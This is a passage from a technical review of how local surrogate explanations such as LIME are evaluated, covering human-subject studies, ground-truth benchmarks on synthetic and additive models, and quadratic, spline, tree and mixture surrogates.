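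The harm from visible weights disappeared in a third experiment, in which 1,000 people estimated the prices themselves before seeing the model. It returned in a fourth experiment, with 800 people, but mostly disappeared when people saw a message that the combination of rooms was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the weights had distracted people from the apartment. A short explanation might therefore work better alongside a warning that the case is unusual.

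These experiments measure the benefit of a short explanation but not the accuracy that a sparse surrogate usually loses. Participants saw the actual model, and the two-feature version lost almost no accuracy. In the ten-feature example, someone who did the arithmetic perfectly with three features would still misjudge f by 2.65 points on a typical case. Someone who used all ten would do worse only if their arithmetic errors were larger than that.

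*Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) also asked online novices to estimate house prices. It questions whether people's ability to predict a model's output is a good proxy for interpretability.

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, tested length more directly. Participants used sets of if-then rules to answer questions about the food or medicine that a fictional system recommended for aliens, so nobody had prior knowledge of the topic. The rule sets had 2, 5 or 10 lines. Each extra line added about a second to the time people took to answer correctly, so ten lines took 8 or 9 seconds longer than two. After correction for multiple tests, this effect was significant for only one of the two topics, which was food according to the text but apparently medicine according to the reported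 p-values. Length had no significant effect on accuracy. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) had also found that longer explanations slowed people down but affected accuracy much less.

This may not apply to LIME, for two reasons. Lage and colleagues kept only the 128 of 300 recruits in the length experiments who passed a set of practice questions, and they told participants to put accuracy before speed. A reader of if-then rules can also skip to the line that applies, whereas a reader of LIME's weighted sum has to include every term. Extra length could easily cause more mistakes with LIME's output.

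The type of question mattered more than the length of the explanation. People took 14 to 21 seconds longer to judge whether changing one fact would change the answer than to work out a recommendation themselves, and their odds of answering correctly were four to five times lower. A refused loan applicant would ask this kind of question, and shortening her explanation from ten lines to two might do little to help her answer it.

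## Tests on models whose structure is known

A tester who knows the formula inside f can derive the correct explanation and compare the surrogate's weights with it directly. The examples with the strict and lenient lenders did this for two features. In larger tests, the tester likewise builds a model with a known formula, or trains one simple enough to read, then works out how each feature affects a prediction and scores LIME's output against those effects.

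Some of these tests are stricter than others. Suppose f = 4x₁ + 3x₂ + 2x₃ and the model ignores seven other features. An explanation with weights of −1, 5 and 0.1 on x₁, x₂ and x₃ passes a test that checks only whether it includes the right features. It fails a test that checks their order of importance, and its weights are far from the model's coefficients.

### Naming the right features

In the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether its explanations included the words a model actually used. They took 2,000 book reviews and 2,000 DVD reviews and trained logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten words for any one review. LIME then explained each of the 400 test reviews in each set with ten words. They measured recall, the share of the words used by the model that appeared in the explanation. Average recall was above 90% for both kinds of model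 on both sets of reviews, well above the 10% or so that ten randomly chosen words would recover from a review with 100 different words.

A procedure that removed the most influential words one at a time did much worse on the trees, because changing a single word often leaves a tree's prediction the same.

Recall doesn't penalize an explanation for including irrelevant words, though. If a model used four words in a review, an explanation that listed those four and six irrelevant ones would still score 100%. Recall also ignores the sign and size of the weights. The test shows that LIME can find a few relevant words among many, but it provides no evidence that the weights on those words are right.

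In another experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues added ten artificial features to the data. In the training and validation data, each feature appeared in 10% of the examples of one class and 20% of the other, but in the test data it appeared equally often in both. They then trained pairs of random forests whose validation accuracy was almost the same but whose test accuracy differed by at least 5%. A simulated user distrusted any artificial feature that appeared in an explanation. This user picked the better forest more often with LIME than with the one-at-a-time procedure. The
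 choice again depended only on which features were listed in the explanations.

*Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) used a more local test, splitting the data into six regions with a known decision tree and giving each region its own linear classifier with known coefficients. LIME selected the three features that the tree used to split the data, which were correct for the whole dataset but wrong for the individual input. It selected the features that mattered inside each region only when the samples had a tenth of the original spread.

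With a small model, a tester can also check whether the named features guarantee the decision, by holding them at the applicant's values and searching every setting of the other features for one that changes the outcome. Ten on/off features have at most 1,024 settings, and a logic solver can do the search for larger trees or formulas. If an applicant meets both conditions, either one alone guarantees a loan from the lenient lender, while the strict lender requires both. Neither LIME's equal weights for the two lenders nor a recall score shows this difference.

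### Correct weights from a formula

Guidotti (2020), in *Evaluating local explanation methods on ground truth*, objects that fidelity only measures whether a surrogate reproduces a classifier's decisions, which it can do for different reasons. Guidotti instead generates transparent classifiers for which the reason behind each decision is known by design.

*The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It* (Rahnama, 2023) describes the version for tabular data. The program generates a polynomial that may include terms such as sines and cosines. For an input x, it finds the closest point on the decision boundary and uses the polynomial's slopes there as the correct weights.

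This choice can matter a great deal. Suppose a classifier accepts an input when x₁² + x₂ is above 4. At the input (0.5, 0), the slopes of this expression along x₁ and x₂ are both 1. At the closest boundary point, about (1.91, 0.37), the slope along x₁ is 3.8 and the slope along x₂ is still 1. A surrogate that perfectly recovered the slopes at (0.5, 0) would therefore score lower in Guidotti's test, even though it would be right about the effect of a small change to the input.

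*Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (Liu, Khandagale and colleagues, 2021) uses Shapley values as the standard instead. Its library, XAI-Bench, draws features from a known distribution, generates labels with a chosen function and trains a model on the result. Because the distribution is known, the library can calculate exactly how the model's average output changes when some features are fixed. With real data, this can only be approximated. One of the library's scores is the correlation between an explanation's weights and the model's true Shapley values. The computing time for this score grows exponentially with the number of features.

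XAI-Bench can calculate these averages with or without the correlations between features. Liu and colleagues recommend ignoring the correlations when explaining why a model denied a loan, since including them can credit features the model never uses. They suggest including the correlations for questions about the data, such as which genes affect the response to a drug.

Scoring explainers by their correlation with Shapley values favors some explainers over others. For f = 3x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃, with every feature averaging zero, the slopes are 3, 2 and 1 everywhere, while the Shapley values at (1, 2, 4) are 3, 4 and 4. Both lists are correct, but their correlation is −0.87. A surrogate with the correct slopes would therefore score badly unless the slopes were first converted to Shapley values.

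According to a summary in Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2023), *Can local explanation techniques explain linear additive models?*, SHAP was more faithful than LIME and MAPLE on XAI-Bench's datasets, and all three became inaccurate when many features were uninformative.

### Random formulas with controlled interactions

Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, test exact amounts. Their models are sums of separate effects, each of which depends on one feature or on a few features jointly:

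F(x) = C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₘ

Each C is the contribution of one effect to the prediction, and the list of contributions is the correct explanation. A program builds the effects at random from operations such as products, logarithms, squares and sines. One resulting formula is x₁ + e^(x₄) + log(x₁x₄) + x₄/x₁, with two other features that the model does not use. Carmichael and Scheirer generated 2,000 formulas with 2 to 1,024 features, up to 95% of them unused, and interactions of up to three features.

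LIME gives one number per feature, so it has nothing to set beside the contribution of an interaction. An algorithm called MatchEffects gets around this by comparing totals:

1. It lists the effects in the model and the attributions in the explanation.
2. It links each effect to every attribution that shares a feature with it.
3. For each connected cluster, it compares the sum of the effects with the sum of the attributions.

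Suppose a lender's model contains an effect of income, an interaction between income and debts, and an effect of age. MatchEffects compares the age attribution with the age effect. It merges income and debts, so an explanation passes if those two attributions have the right total, however it divides the total between them. If a model had one interaction among all its features, an explanation would need only the right overall total to pass. Carmichael and Scheirer recognise this and report a second score for how finely the two lists match.

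They measured the gap between the lists by Euclidean distance, which reflects its size, and cosine distance, which reflects only direction. A cosine distance of 0 means the contributions are in the right proportions, 1 means the lists are unrelated, and 2 means every sign is wrong. Every explainer's errors grew with the number of features, the number of interactions and the order of the interactions in the formulas. SHAP had the smallest errors. Whether LIME or MAPLE did better depended on the distance used.

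The matching favours SHAP more than Carmichael and Scheirer acknowledge. Clusters never share a feature, so the model is a sum of separate functions, one per cluster. Exact SHAP values within a cluster add up to that function's output minus its average, and the test adds the true average back. They would therefore score perfectly on every formula, whatever interactions it contained. SHAP's errors must come from estimating the values, which is harder with many features, and they do not measure how well SHAP divides an interaction between its features.

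For the formula above, which has a single cluster, the same argument implies that SHAP's error should be the same at every input. But Carmichael and Scheirer show the error growing as one feature approaches zero, which suggests a numerical problem.

### The formulas LIME couldn't explain

LIME produced explanations for only 39% of the formulas, compared with 91% for SHAP, 82% for partial dependence plots and 80% for MAPLE. Carmichael and Scheirer attribute LIME's failures to invalid perturbations. Suppose a formula takes the logarithm of a feature spread evenly between 0 and 1. With binning switched off, as in this experiment, LIME draws its perturbed copies from a normal distribution, and about 4% of them would have a negative value for that feature. The formula is undefined for those copies, so the regression can't run. SHAP fills in missing features with values based on the data, which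 are much less likely to fall outside the permitted range.

The averages leave out these failures. LIME seemed to improve as the number of features rose, because among the largest formulas it succeeded only on the simpler ones. SHAP's average includes at least half of the formulas that LIME's average leaves out. Comparing the methods only on formulas that both could explain would have removed this bias, and LIME would probably have looked worse.

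The 39% doesn't indicate how often LIME works in practice. A trained forest or neural network returns a number for almost any input, however odd, so a bank using LIME would rarely see this kind of failure.

### Additive models of real data

Carmichael and Scheirer also trained two kinds of model with known additive structure on real data. Generalised additive models (GAMs) add up smooth curves, and the neural networks add up the outputs of separate small networks. The table gives average cosine distances. FICO is a set of applications for home-equity credit, and MNIST is a set of handwritten digits.

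| Data | Model | LIME | SHAP | Partial dependence | MAPLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | GAM | 0.709 | 0.001 | 0.340 | 0.652 |
| Boston house prices | Neural network | 0.182 | 0.001 | 0.278 | 0.431 |
| COMPAS criminal records | GAM | 0.781 | 0.000 | 0.821 | 0.863 |
| COMPAS criminal records | Neural network | 0.062 | 0.001 | 0.328 | 0.274 |
| FICO | GAM | 0.949 | 0.003 | 0.795 | 0.962 |
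| FICO | Neural network | 0.193 | 0.001 | 0.761 | 0.270 |
| MNIST | Convolutional network | 0.253 | 0.049 | 0.660 | 0.318 |

LIME's distances of 0.78 on the COMPAS additive model and 0.95 on the FICO one were much worse than SHAP's, but the comparison was uneven. SHAP's attributions leave out each feature's average contribution, so Carmichael and Scheirer added the true averages back, using knowledge of the model that an ordinary user lacks. For LIME, whose attributions are slopes, they multiplied each weight by the feature's value and added nothing.

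Suppose, for example, that one effect is 5 + x₁ and the other is x₂, with both features averaging zero. At (1, 3), the true contributions are 6 and 3. SHAP returns 1 and 3, which become 6 and 3 when each effect's average is added back, so its distance is 0. A surrogate with exactly the right weights also gives 1 and 3, but its distance is 0.29. Moving the 5 into the model's overall constant would leave every prediction unchanged but reduce the surrogate's distance to 0.

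The partial dependence results suggest that such constants affect the real table too. For a sum of one-feature effects, a partial dependence curve has exactly the right shape and can be wrong only by a constant. The COMPAS models consist almost entirely of such effects, yet partial dependence has a distance of 0.82 on the GAM. Carmichael and Scheirer note that some of the explained curves follow the true ones but are offset.

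Constant offsets don't explain all of LIME's errors. One feature in the Boston data is derived from the share of Black residents in a town. For the neural network, LIME roughly matched this feature's average contribution but missed how the contribution changed with the feature's value. Its typical error was about three times the interquartile range of the true contributions, compared with 0.13 times for SHAP. The table is therefore good evidence that weight times value can be a poor estimate of a contribution, but weaker evidence that LIME's slopes are wrong.

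### Accurate predictions and correct attributions

The sum of an explanation's contributions is also a prediction of f's output. To test whether explainers that predict f well also attribute well, Carmichael and Scheirer ranked the explainers on both and correlated the ranks. The correlation was 0.995 for the Boston GAM and 1.0 for the COMPAS network, but only 0.35 for the Boston network, 0.41 for MNIST and 0.2 for the FICO GAM. They conclude that an explainer can predict accurately without being faithful, and vice versa.

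The paper is right that a high R² doesn't guarantee correct weights. An explanation that gives income 2 points too many and debts 2 points too few still predicts f perfectly, because the errors cancel. The correlations add little evidence, since they compare only four or five explainers. With four, a random ordering would produce a correlation of 0.8 or more one time in six. All the correlations are positive, so good predictions may still be a useful sign that the weights are right.

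### Disagreement over the right answer

Many benchmarks derive the correct explanation from the formula that generated the data, then train a separate model and explain that model. Rahnama argues that this creates a "blame problem", because when the explanation differs from the formula, the explainer may be wrong or the model may have learned something else.

Even a perfect model can give weight to a feature that looks irrelevant in the data. Suppose an applicant's reported income is her true income plus a bookkeeping error, and a second feature records the error. The best model of true income subtracts the second feature from the first, so it gives the error a weight of −1. But the error has no relationship with true income, so a benchmark based on such relationships would label it irrelevant. A surrogate that correctly reported f's weight of −1 would therefore fail the test.

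*XAI-Units* (2025) similarly argues that correct answers derived from synthetic data are trustworthy only alongside handcrafted models, because many different models can fit the same data about equally well. Rahnama also applies the blame problem to Guidotti's method, but Guidotti's generator produces the classifier itself, so a tester can explain that classifier without a training step between the formula and the explanation. The objection holds only when someone uses the formula to label data and trains another model on those data.

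Rahnama also finds the blame problem in removal tests. In one example, LIME highlights a bird's body, but the network still recognises a bird after the body is removed, so the result counts against LIME. This example assumes that LIME was correct. If the network doesn't need the body, the highlighted patches may explain the network poorly, even if they make sense as a description of a bird.

Taking the correct answer from the explained model avoids the blame problem, but researchers still disagree about which number to use. Rahnama and colleagues reject the weights of a logistic regression as a standard because they are the same for every input and therefore global. They instead use weight times feature value, on the log-odds scale. Their objection to weights seems mistaken, because a linear function has the same slope everywhere, so a correct local slope should also be the same everywhere.

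Weight times value has a drawback too, because it depends on where a feature's scale starts. Suppose a model adds 0.01 to the score per year of age, so a 36-year-old woman's age contributes 0.36. If the bank records her birth year, 1990, instead, the weight becomes −0.01 and the contribution −19.90, even though adjusting the model's constant keeps every score the same. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) multiplies the weight by the difference between the value and its average. With an average age of 40, this gives −0.04 on either scale. This product explains why her score differs from the average, while the weight alone gives the effect of changing a feature.

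The zero point may also explain some of the failures that Rahnama and colleagues reported. Across 40 tabular datasets, LIME and SHAP passed their test on linear regressions but frequently failed it on logistic regressions and naive Bayes models. The explainers received the log-odds, which can be curved for naive Bayes but are exactly linear for logistic regression, so curvature cannot have caused the failures on logistic regression.

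One candidate is categorical features, which many of the classification datasets contain. Suppose home ownership adds 2 to the log-odds and 30% of applicants own a home. For an applicant who doesn't, weight times value is 0, but the correct SHAP value is 2 × (0 − 0.3) = −0.6. A test that scores explanations against weight times value would therefore count the correct SHAP value as an error. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues, 2021) had already linked measured accuracy to data normalisation and the choice of similarity score.

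Both research groups argue that an explainer that fails on simple models shouldn't be trusted on complex ones. This is a reasonable default, but in the real-data table LIME did better on every additive neural network than on the matching GAM, so its performance doesn't simply worsen as models get more complex. Success on simple models is an even weaker guide to performance on complex ones, as Rahnama concedes, because a method that explains a linear model may fail on a nonlinear one.

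### Recent benchmarks with planted interactions

Some recent work still relies on trained models. *Explanations Go Linear* (2025) uses Guidotti's framework but adds datasets without a transparent classifier. It trains tree ensembles on these datasets and scores local explanations of the ensembles against a fixed ranking of the features. A low score could therefore mean either that the explanation is wrong or that the ensemble doesn't follow that ranking.

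*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) separates the two sources of error by running every experiment twice. The first run applies the explainer to the true formula, so any error comes from the explainer. The second applies it to a random forest, a boosted model and a neural network trained on noisy samples from that formula, and any additional error includes interactions that the models learned but that are absent from the formula. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) draws the same distinction and builds settings in which a tester can remove a feature without creating an unnatural input.

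One of the planted formulas in *How do features act in an individual prediction?* is x₁ + x₂ + 5x₃x₄, with independent features spread evenly between 0 and 1. Most of the variation in the product comes from the main effects of x₃ and x₄, although the interaction looks dominant. A linear surrogate fitted over the whole range would have an R² of 0.87, so a high R² wouldn't rule out a planted interaction. Selbæk and Hammer avoid this problem by planting pure interactions, with separate settings for interaction strength and correlation.

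*LLM GerryMandering* (2026) plants interactions in language models' real answers by shifting the answers of every persona with a chosen combination of traits by a known amount. If no interactions are planted, every interaction a method reports is a false alarm. The benchmark doesn't test local surrogates, but with planted interactions it measures both precision and recall, whereas the 2016 test of LIME measured only recall.

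A tester could apply the same idea to a bank's model by adding a known interaction to its scores and explaining the altered model. For LIME, this would reveal less than it seems to. If LIME uses the same perturbed copies of the input and has no limit on the number of features, its explanation of the altered model is its explanation of the original plus its explanation of the added interaction. The weights would therefore change by exactly the weights LIME would give the interaction alone, whichever bank's model was used.

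## Quadratic, spline, tree and mixture surrogates

A more flexible surrogate can reproduce bends, jumps and interactions that a linear surrogate misses, but each kind suits only some shapes of f. For an applicant exactly at a lender's income threshold, the best line has an R² of 0.64, while a decision tree with a single split fits the lender's output perfectly. If the output instead rises linearly with income, the line fits perfectly and the single-split tree has an R² of 0.64.

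### Quadratic surrogates

A quadratic surrogate adds the square of every feature and the product of every pair to the weighted sum. With u = x′ − x as the distance moved from the input,

g(x′) = c + Σ bᵢuᵢ + Σ aᵢuᵢ² + Σ aᵢⱼuᵢuⱼ

A quadratic surrogate reproduces x² and x₁ · x₂ exactly, so it removes all the error that the curvature formula describes. It doesn't improve the fit for the applicant at the threshold. The lender's output is 0.5 above its average on one side of her and 0.5 below on the other, while u² is the same on both sides, so the squared term is uncorrelated with the output and R² stays at 0.64.

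In a quadratic surrogate, the squared terms add nothing for on/off features, because 0 and 1 are their own squares. LIME's default bins turn numeric features into on/off features, so only the products of different features can improve on the linear fit.

Bramhall, Horn and colleagues (2020), in *QLIME*, replaced LIME's linear relationships with quadratic ones and tested the method on a model that predicts successful job placements for a global staffing company. They report small improvements in mean squared error, of 3.8% and 2.9%. If a linear surrogate left 25% of f's variance unexplained, a 3.8% improvement would reduce that to about 24%, so most of the unexplained variance was probably not quadratic either.

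A quadratic surrogate is longer than a linear one. With d features, a full quadratic has (d + 1)(d + 2)/2 coefficients. For 13 features that is 105, compared with 14 for a linear surrogate, and 78 of the extra coefficients belong to pairs of features. For an image with 200 super-pixels it is 20,301, far more than the 1,000 copies that LIME draws by default.

### Hinge functions

Multivariate adaptive regression splines (MARS), which Friedman introduced in 1991, build a surrogate from hinge functions. The hinge (x − t)₊ equals x − t when x is above the knot t, and zero otherwise. Its mirror image, (t − x)₊, is non-zero only below the knot. MARS adds hinges step by step, choosing knots from the values in the sample, and can multiply hinges in different features to represent interactions.

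Suppose the loan applicant earns £22,000 and the surrogate, with income in thousands of pounds and everything else held fixed, is

g = 0.77 − 0.02 · (25 − income)₊ + 0.005 · (income − 25)₊

At £22,000, this gives her a score of 0.71. Each extra £1,000 adds 0.02 up to £25,000 and only 0.005 after that, so she needs £31,000 to reach 0.80. A straight line with the slope at £22,000 would put the figure at £26,500.

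Hinges can also approximate curves and jumps. For f(x) = x² at x₀ = 0, the best line has an R² of 0, while a pair of hinges with a knot at 0 has an R² of 0.88. Two knots close together form a steep ramp, which can approximate a step as closely as the samples allow.

### HF-LIME

*Beyond Linear Surrogates* combines MARS with a different way of sampling, in a method called HF-LIME (high-fidelity LIME). For an input x with n features, the program works as follows:

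1. It draws n standard normal numbers and divides the list by its length, which gives a random direction.
2. It draws a distance r from the distribution F(r) = ∫₀ʳ K(s)sⁿ⁻¹ds / ∫₀ᴿ K(s)sⁿ⁻¹ds. K is the distance kernel, R is the radius of the ball, and the factor sⁿ⁻¹ allows for the greater room at larger distances.
3. It moves from x by r in that direction and runs f on the resulting point.
4. After repeating this for every sample, it fits a MARS surrogate to f's outputs, with a limit on the number of terms and on how many features a term may combine.
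5. It converts the surrogate into a list of feature contributions.

With a Gaussian kernel, the samples follow a normal distribution around x with spread σ, except that the ball excludes the most distant 1% or less. As in GLIME, the kernel width therefore controls where the samples fall instead of how much weight they get. This sampling scheme comes from LEMON (Collaris et al., 2023), which fits an ordinary linear surrogate to the samples.

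The researchers compared LIME, LEMON and HF-LIME on five datasets (wine, diabetes, breast cancer, credit and liver patients). For each dataset they trained a naive Bayes classifier, a random forest of 200 trees and a neural network with three hidden layers, and they tried six kernel widths, for a total of 90 comparisons. In each, they drew 50,000 samples from the ball, calculated the RMSE between the model's probabilities and the surrogate's outputs, and averaged over all inputs in the dataset. The table shows some of the results.

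| Data and model | Kernel width | LIME | LEMON | HF-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine, random forest | 0.3 | 0.118 | 0.051 | 0.017 |
| Diabetes, neural network | 0.1 | 0.018 | 0.015 | 0.001 |
| Credit, neural network | 1.0 | 0.269 | 0.250 | 0.234 |
| Wine, neural network | 0.1 | 0.064 | 0.007 | 0.008 |
| Breast cancer, neural network | LIME's default | 0.985 | 0.228 | 0.287 |
| Breast cancer, naive Bayes | LIME's default | 0.513 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

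On average, HF-LIME's RMSE was 64.8% lower than LIME's and 32% lower than LEMON's. The text says HF-LIME consistently had the lowest error, but LEMON's was lower in two of the 90 comparisons, both on neural networks. One was the default-width test on the breast cancer data, where the paper compares HF-LIME's 0.287 with LIME's 0.985 but leaves out LEMON's 0.228.

### How much of the gain comes from sampling

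LEMON uses a linear surrogate, as LIME does, but its RMSE was 47% lower. If LIME's error is 100, LEMON's is 53 and HF-LIME's is about 35, so changing the sampling accounts for 47 of the roughly 65 points of total reduction. The split might be different if the surrogate were changed first, but the study didn't test MARS on LIME's own samples.

The choice of test region also explains part of LIME's deficit. A constant prediction of 0.5 can never have an RMSE above 0.5 against a probability, yet LIME's average RMSE exceeds 0.5 in 14 of the 90 comparisons, 12 of them at the two largest widths. At those widths the ball extends well beyond the data. With 13 features, LIME's default width is 2.7, so if the features have a standard deviation of 1, a typical sample differs from x by 2.7 standard deviations on every feature. LIME draws its copies from the range of the training data and does not sample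 this outer region, where its line can run far above 1 or below 0. LEMON and HF-LIME sample from exactly the test distribution.

The wide test region probably also explains the tiny errors for naive Bayes on the breast cancer data. An RMSE of 0.001 for a linear surrogate suggests that naive Bayes returns almost the same probability throughout the ball. If so, the low error is not evidence that the surrogate's weights are right.

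The benefit of adding MARS to LEMON's sampling depends on the model. Averaging the relevant results for each model gives reductions of 47% for random forests, 26% for naive Bayes and 23% for neural networks. The larger reduction for random forests makes sense because their output changes in steps, which hinge functions can follow more closely than a line can. For neural networks on the credit data, the gain is only 4% to 11% at widths of 0.3 and above. Interactions among many features could be one reason, because the surrogate has a limited number of terms to represent them.

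### Regression trees

A regression tree divides the inputs with a series of yes-or-no questions and assigns one number to each final group, or leaf. It suits models with thresholds and needs only three leaves to reproduce the strict lender: refuse if income is low, otherwise refuse if the payment record is poor, otherwise lend. Its outputs are averages of f's outputs, so they can't be impossible probabilities like the −0.25 that the linear surrogate gave for an applicant who met neither condition.

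Trees approximate sums poorly. If f is the sum of ten equally important features, a tree that splits once on each has 1,024 leaves but an R² of only 0.64. A linear surrogate fits the same function exactly with 11 coefficients.

*LIMEtree* fits a regression tree to the on/off features LIME uses. Each leaf gives probabilities for several classes, so explanations of "why a husky?" and "why not a wolf?" come from the same tree and can't contradict each other. LIMEtree adds splits until the weighted error falls below a threshold the user sets. The user can then see the tree, the importance of each feature, the rule that leads to a leaf, similar examples, answers to what-if questions, or counterfactuals.

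The paper gives a guarantee of full fidelity under certain conditions. A tree over on/off features can match f on every combination if it has enough leaves, but with 20 super-pixels that could mean about a million leaves. A program that stops when no single split reduces the error can also fail to find an exact tree. In the fraud check that flags an application when exactly one of two features is present, splitting on either feature alone doesn't reduce the error, so such a program would return a constant even though a tree with four leaves would match f exactly.

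### Trees with a line in every leaf

A tree with a linear model in each leaf combines the strengths of trees and linear models. Hu, Chen and colleagues at Wells Fargo built such a tree in *Locally Interpretable Models and Effects based on Supervised Partitioning (LIME-SUP)* (2018). It covers the whole input space rather than the surroundings of one input. At each step the algorithm tries possible splits, fits a linear model on each side, and keeps the split that reduces the error most. It stops splitting where a linear model already fits well. A second version looks for splits where the slopes of f change.

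They tested it on 50,000 simulated cases with independent standard normal features and the log-odds

−1 + 0.5x₁ + 1.5(x₂ − 1)₊ − 0.5x₃² + 0.5x₄(x₅ + x₆)

A gradient boosting model learned to predict the outcomes, and a surrogate tree explained that model. A single linear model had an R² of 0.27, compared with 0.83 for the tree with eight leaves.

The splits show how a tree can approximate curvature and interactions. The program split first on x₃ near zero. For the formula itself, the best line has a slope in x₃ of about −1.1 above zero and 1.1 below it, while a single line over the whole range has a slope of 0. The program then split on x₄, which separates cases where x₅ and x₆ raise the score by about 0.4 per unit from cases where they lower it by the same amount. Next, it split on x₂, giving slopes close to 0 on one side and 1.5 on the other. The slope of x₄ should be near zero in every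 leaf, so a reader who looked only at the coefficients and ignored the splits would miss that x₄ is one of the most important features.

For comparison, Hu and colleagues implemented KLIME, a method the software company H2O proposed in 2017. KLIME groups similar inputs by their feature values alone and fits a linear model to each group. The table gives R² on test data, and the KLIME scores are for the best of three versions.

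| Data | Tree with linear leaves | KLIME |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Personal loans | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| Home lending | 0.975 | 0.962 |

Both methods had the same number of pieces, so the gain comes from using f to choose where to divide the inputs. On the simulated data, the tree beat KLIME even within each of KLIME's own groups. On the home lending data, there was little room for improvement.

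A tree with eight leaves and seven coefficients per leaf has 56 coefficients in total. A full quadratic in six features has 28 and would have an R² of about 0.98 on the simulation's formula, though this formula is unusually well suited to a quadratic because only the bend in x₂ isn't quadratic. The tree's advantage is that an applicant needs to read only her own leaf, which gives a short linear explanation and states which cases it covers. This directly addresses Ribeiro and colleagues' complaint that users can't tell where a local explanation stops applying.

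### Neural decision trees

*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, from March 2026, uses a tree surrogate with soft splits. The method fits an ordinary tree to the perturbed copies and rewrites it as a small neural network with the same splits and leaves. It then replaces each hard threshold with the smooth function tanh(γu), where u is the distance from the threshold, and retrains the network to match f. The splits are gradual when γ is small and become nearly hard as it increases.

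The model being explained was a neural network with four hidden layers. The table gives the average R² for linear LIME, GLIME (also linear, but samples close to x), an ordinary tree and the neural tree.

| Dataset | LIME | GLIME | Tree | Neural tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Iris | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Wine | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Digits | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
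| Forest cover | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| California house prices | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Diabetes | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.92 |
| Ames house prices | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.71 |

The neural tree scores highest on six datasets, but on Ames house prices even plain LIME beats it. That dataset has 80 features, and a linear surrogate like LIME's would do well there if the model being explained adds up many small effects.

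Across the eight datasets, the mean R² is 0.51 for LIME, 0.66 for GLIME and 0.75 for the neural tree. As with HF-LIME, better sampling with a linear surrogate achieves much of the improvement, in this case nearly two-thirds. GLIME also beats the ordinary tree on six datasets. These comparisons are rough because the paper's definition of fidelity doesn't fix a common test region for all methods. It also doesn't separate the samples used to fit a surrogate from those used to judge it, and using the same samples for both would favour the more flexible surrogates.

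According to an appendix, linear LIME's R² often falls below 0.2 when the explained network has three or more hidden layers. This is hard to reconcile with the table, where the network has four hidden layers and LIME's R² is never below 0.24.

The paper argues that a user can still trace an input from the root of a neural tree to a leaf, but this is doubtful at γ = 1, the setting used in the experiments. With features scaled from 0 to 1, an income that exceeds the threshold by half the range gives tanh(0.5) = 0.46, which amounts to counting the applicant as 73% above the threshold and 27% below. Unless retraining sharpens the splits, every input follows every path to some extent.

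Explanations also varied more between runs. On the digits data, the average cosine similarity between repeated explanations of the same input was 0.82, compared with 0.98 for linear LIME. The paper suggests that this variation could raise the chance of finding the most faithful explanation, but that doesn't help someone who receives only one.

### Mixtures and regions of similar behaviour

Another approach fits several lines and treats each sample as belonging to one of them. Guo and colleagues proposed LEMNA in 2018 for security applications, and *Beyond Linear Surrogates* describes it as using a Gaussian mixture model to approximate non-linear boundaries. Fitting a mixture of linear regressions means estimating each line, the spread of the samples around it and the share of samples that belong to it.

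A mixture can represent f(x) = |x| with two lines, x and −x, each with a share of one half. But the shares alone don't determine which line applies at a given input x′. With fixed shares, the mixture's average prediction is a weighted average of lines, which is itself a line, in this case 0 everywhere. Choosing whichever line is closer to f(x′) would give a perfect score, but it requires already knowing f(x′), the value being predicted. A mixture therefore gains fidelity over a linear surrogate only if it has a rule for choosing between the lines based on the features.

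Mixtures can also guide sampling. GMM-LIME fits a Gaussian mixture to the training data and draws its perturbed samples from the cluster that contains x. In *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, GMM-LIME scored no better than ordinary LIME on seven of the eight datasets.

*MASALA*, by Anwar, Griffiths and colleagues, chooses the region before fitting the line. For each feature separately, it groups neighbouring training points where f's predictions follow similar trends along that feature. To explain x, it takes the training points in the same group as x on every feature and fits a linear model to f's predictions for them. There is no kernel width to set, and repeated explanations of x are identical.

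Because the program examines one feature at a time, it can miss regions that an interaction creates. In the simulation by Hu and colleagues, x₅ has a positive effect for half the cases and a negative effect for the other half, so the predictions would show no average trend along it. Requiring a match on every feature can also leave very few points. With 24 independent features, each split into two equally common groups, there would be nearly 17 million combinations. Correlations between features would reduce this number.

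Anwar and colleagues tested 20 inputs from each of two datasets and measured only the gap between f(x) and g(x) at each input. For a model that predicts the remaining life of aircraft engines, MASALA's average gap was 35.9, compared with 60.5 for the best alternative. For a model of air temperature at Heathrow, MASALA's gap was 0.50, compared with 0.00 for LIME with a narrow kernel.

This is weak evidence either way, because a constant equal to f(x) would also have a gap of zero. MASALA's gap of 35.9 is still large for a surrogate at the input it explains, given that the engine model's typical error in predicting remaining life was 59.5. LIME's gap on the engine data was the same, 70.84, at three kernel widths, which suggests those fits failed for some numerical reason.

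### Whether people can use the longer explanation

The families differ a great deal in how much they ask of a reader. The table gives sizes for 13 features.

| Surrogate | Numbers in the full surrogate |
|---|---|
| Linear | 14 coefficients |
| Linear plus squares | 27 coefficients |
| Full quadratic | 105 coefficients |
| MARS with 20 hinge functions and no products | 21 coefficients and 20 knots |
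| Tree with 8 leaves | 8 values and 7 thresholds |
| Tree with 8 linear leaves | 112 coefficients and 7 thresholds |
| Neural tree built from 8 leaves | up to 171 parameters |

*Beyond Linear Surrogates* doesn't report how many hinge functions its surrogates used, so readers can't weigh its RMSE figures against the length of the explanations.

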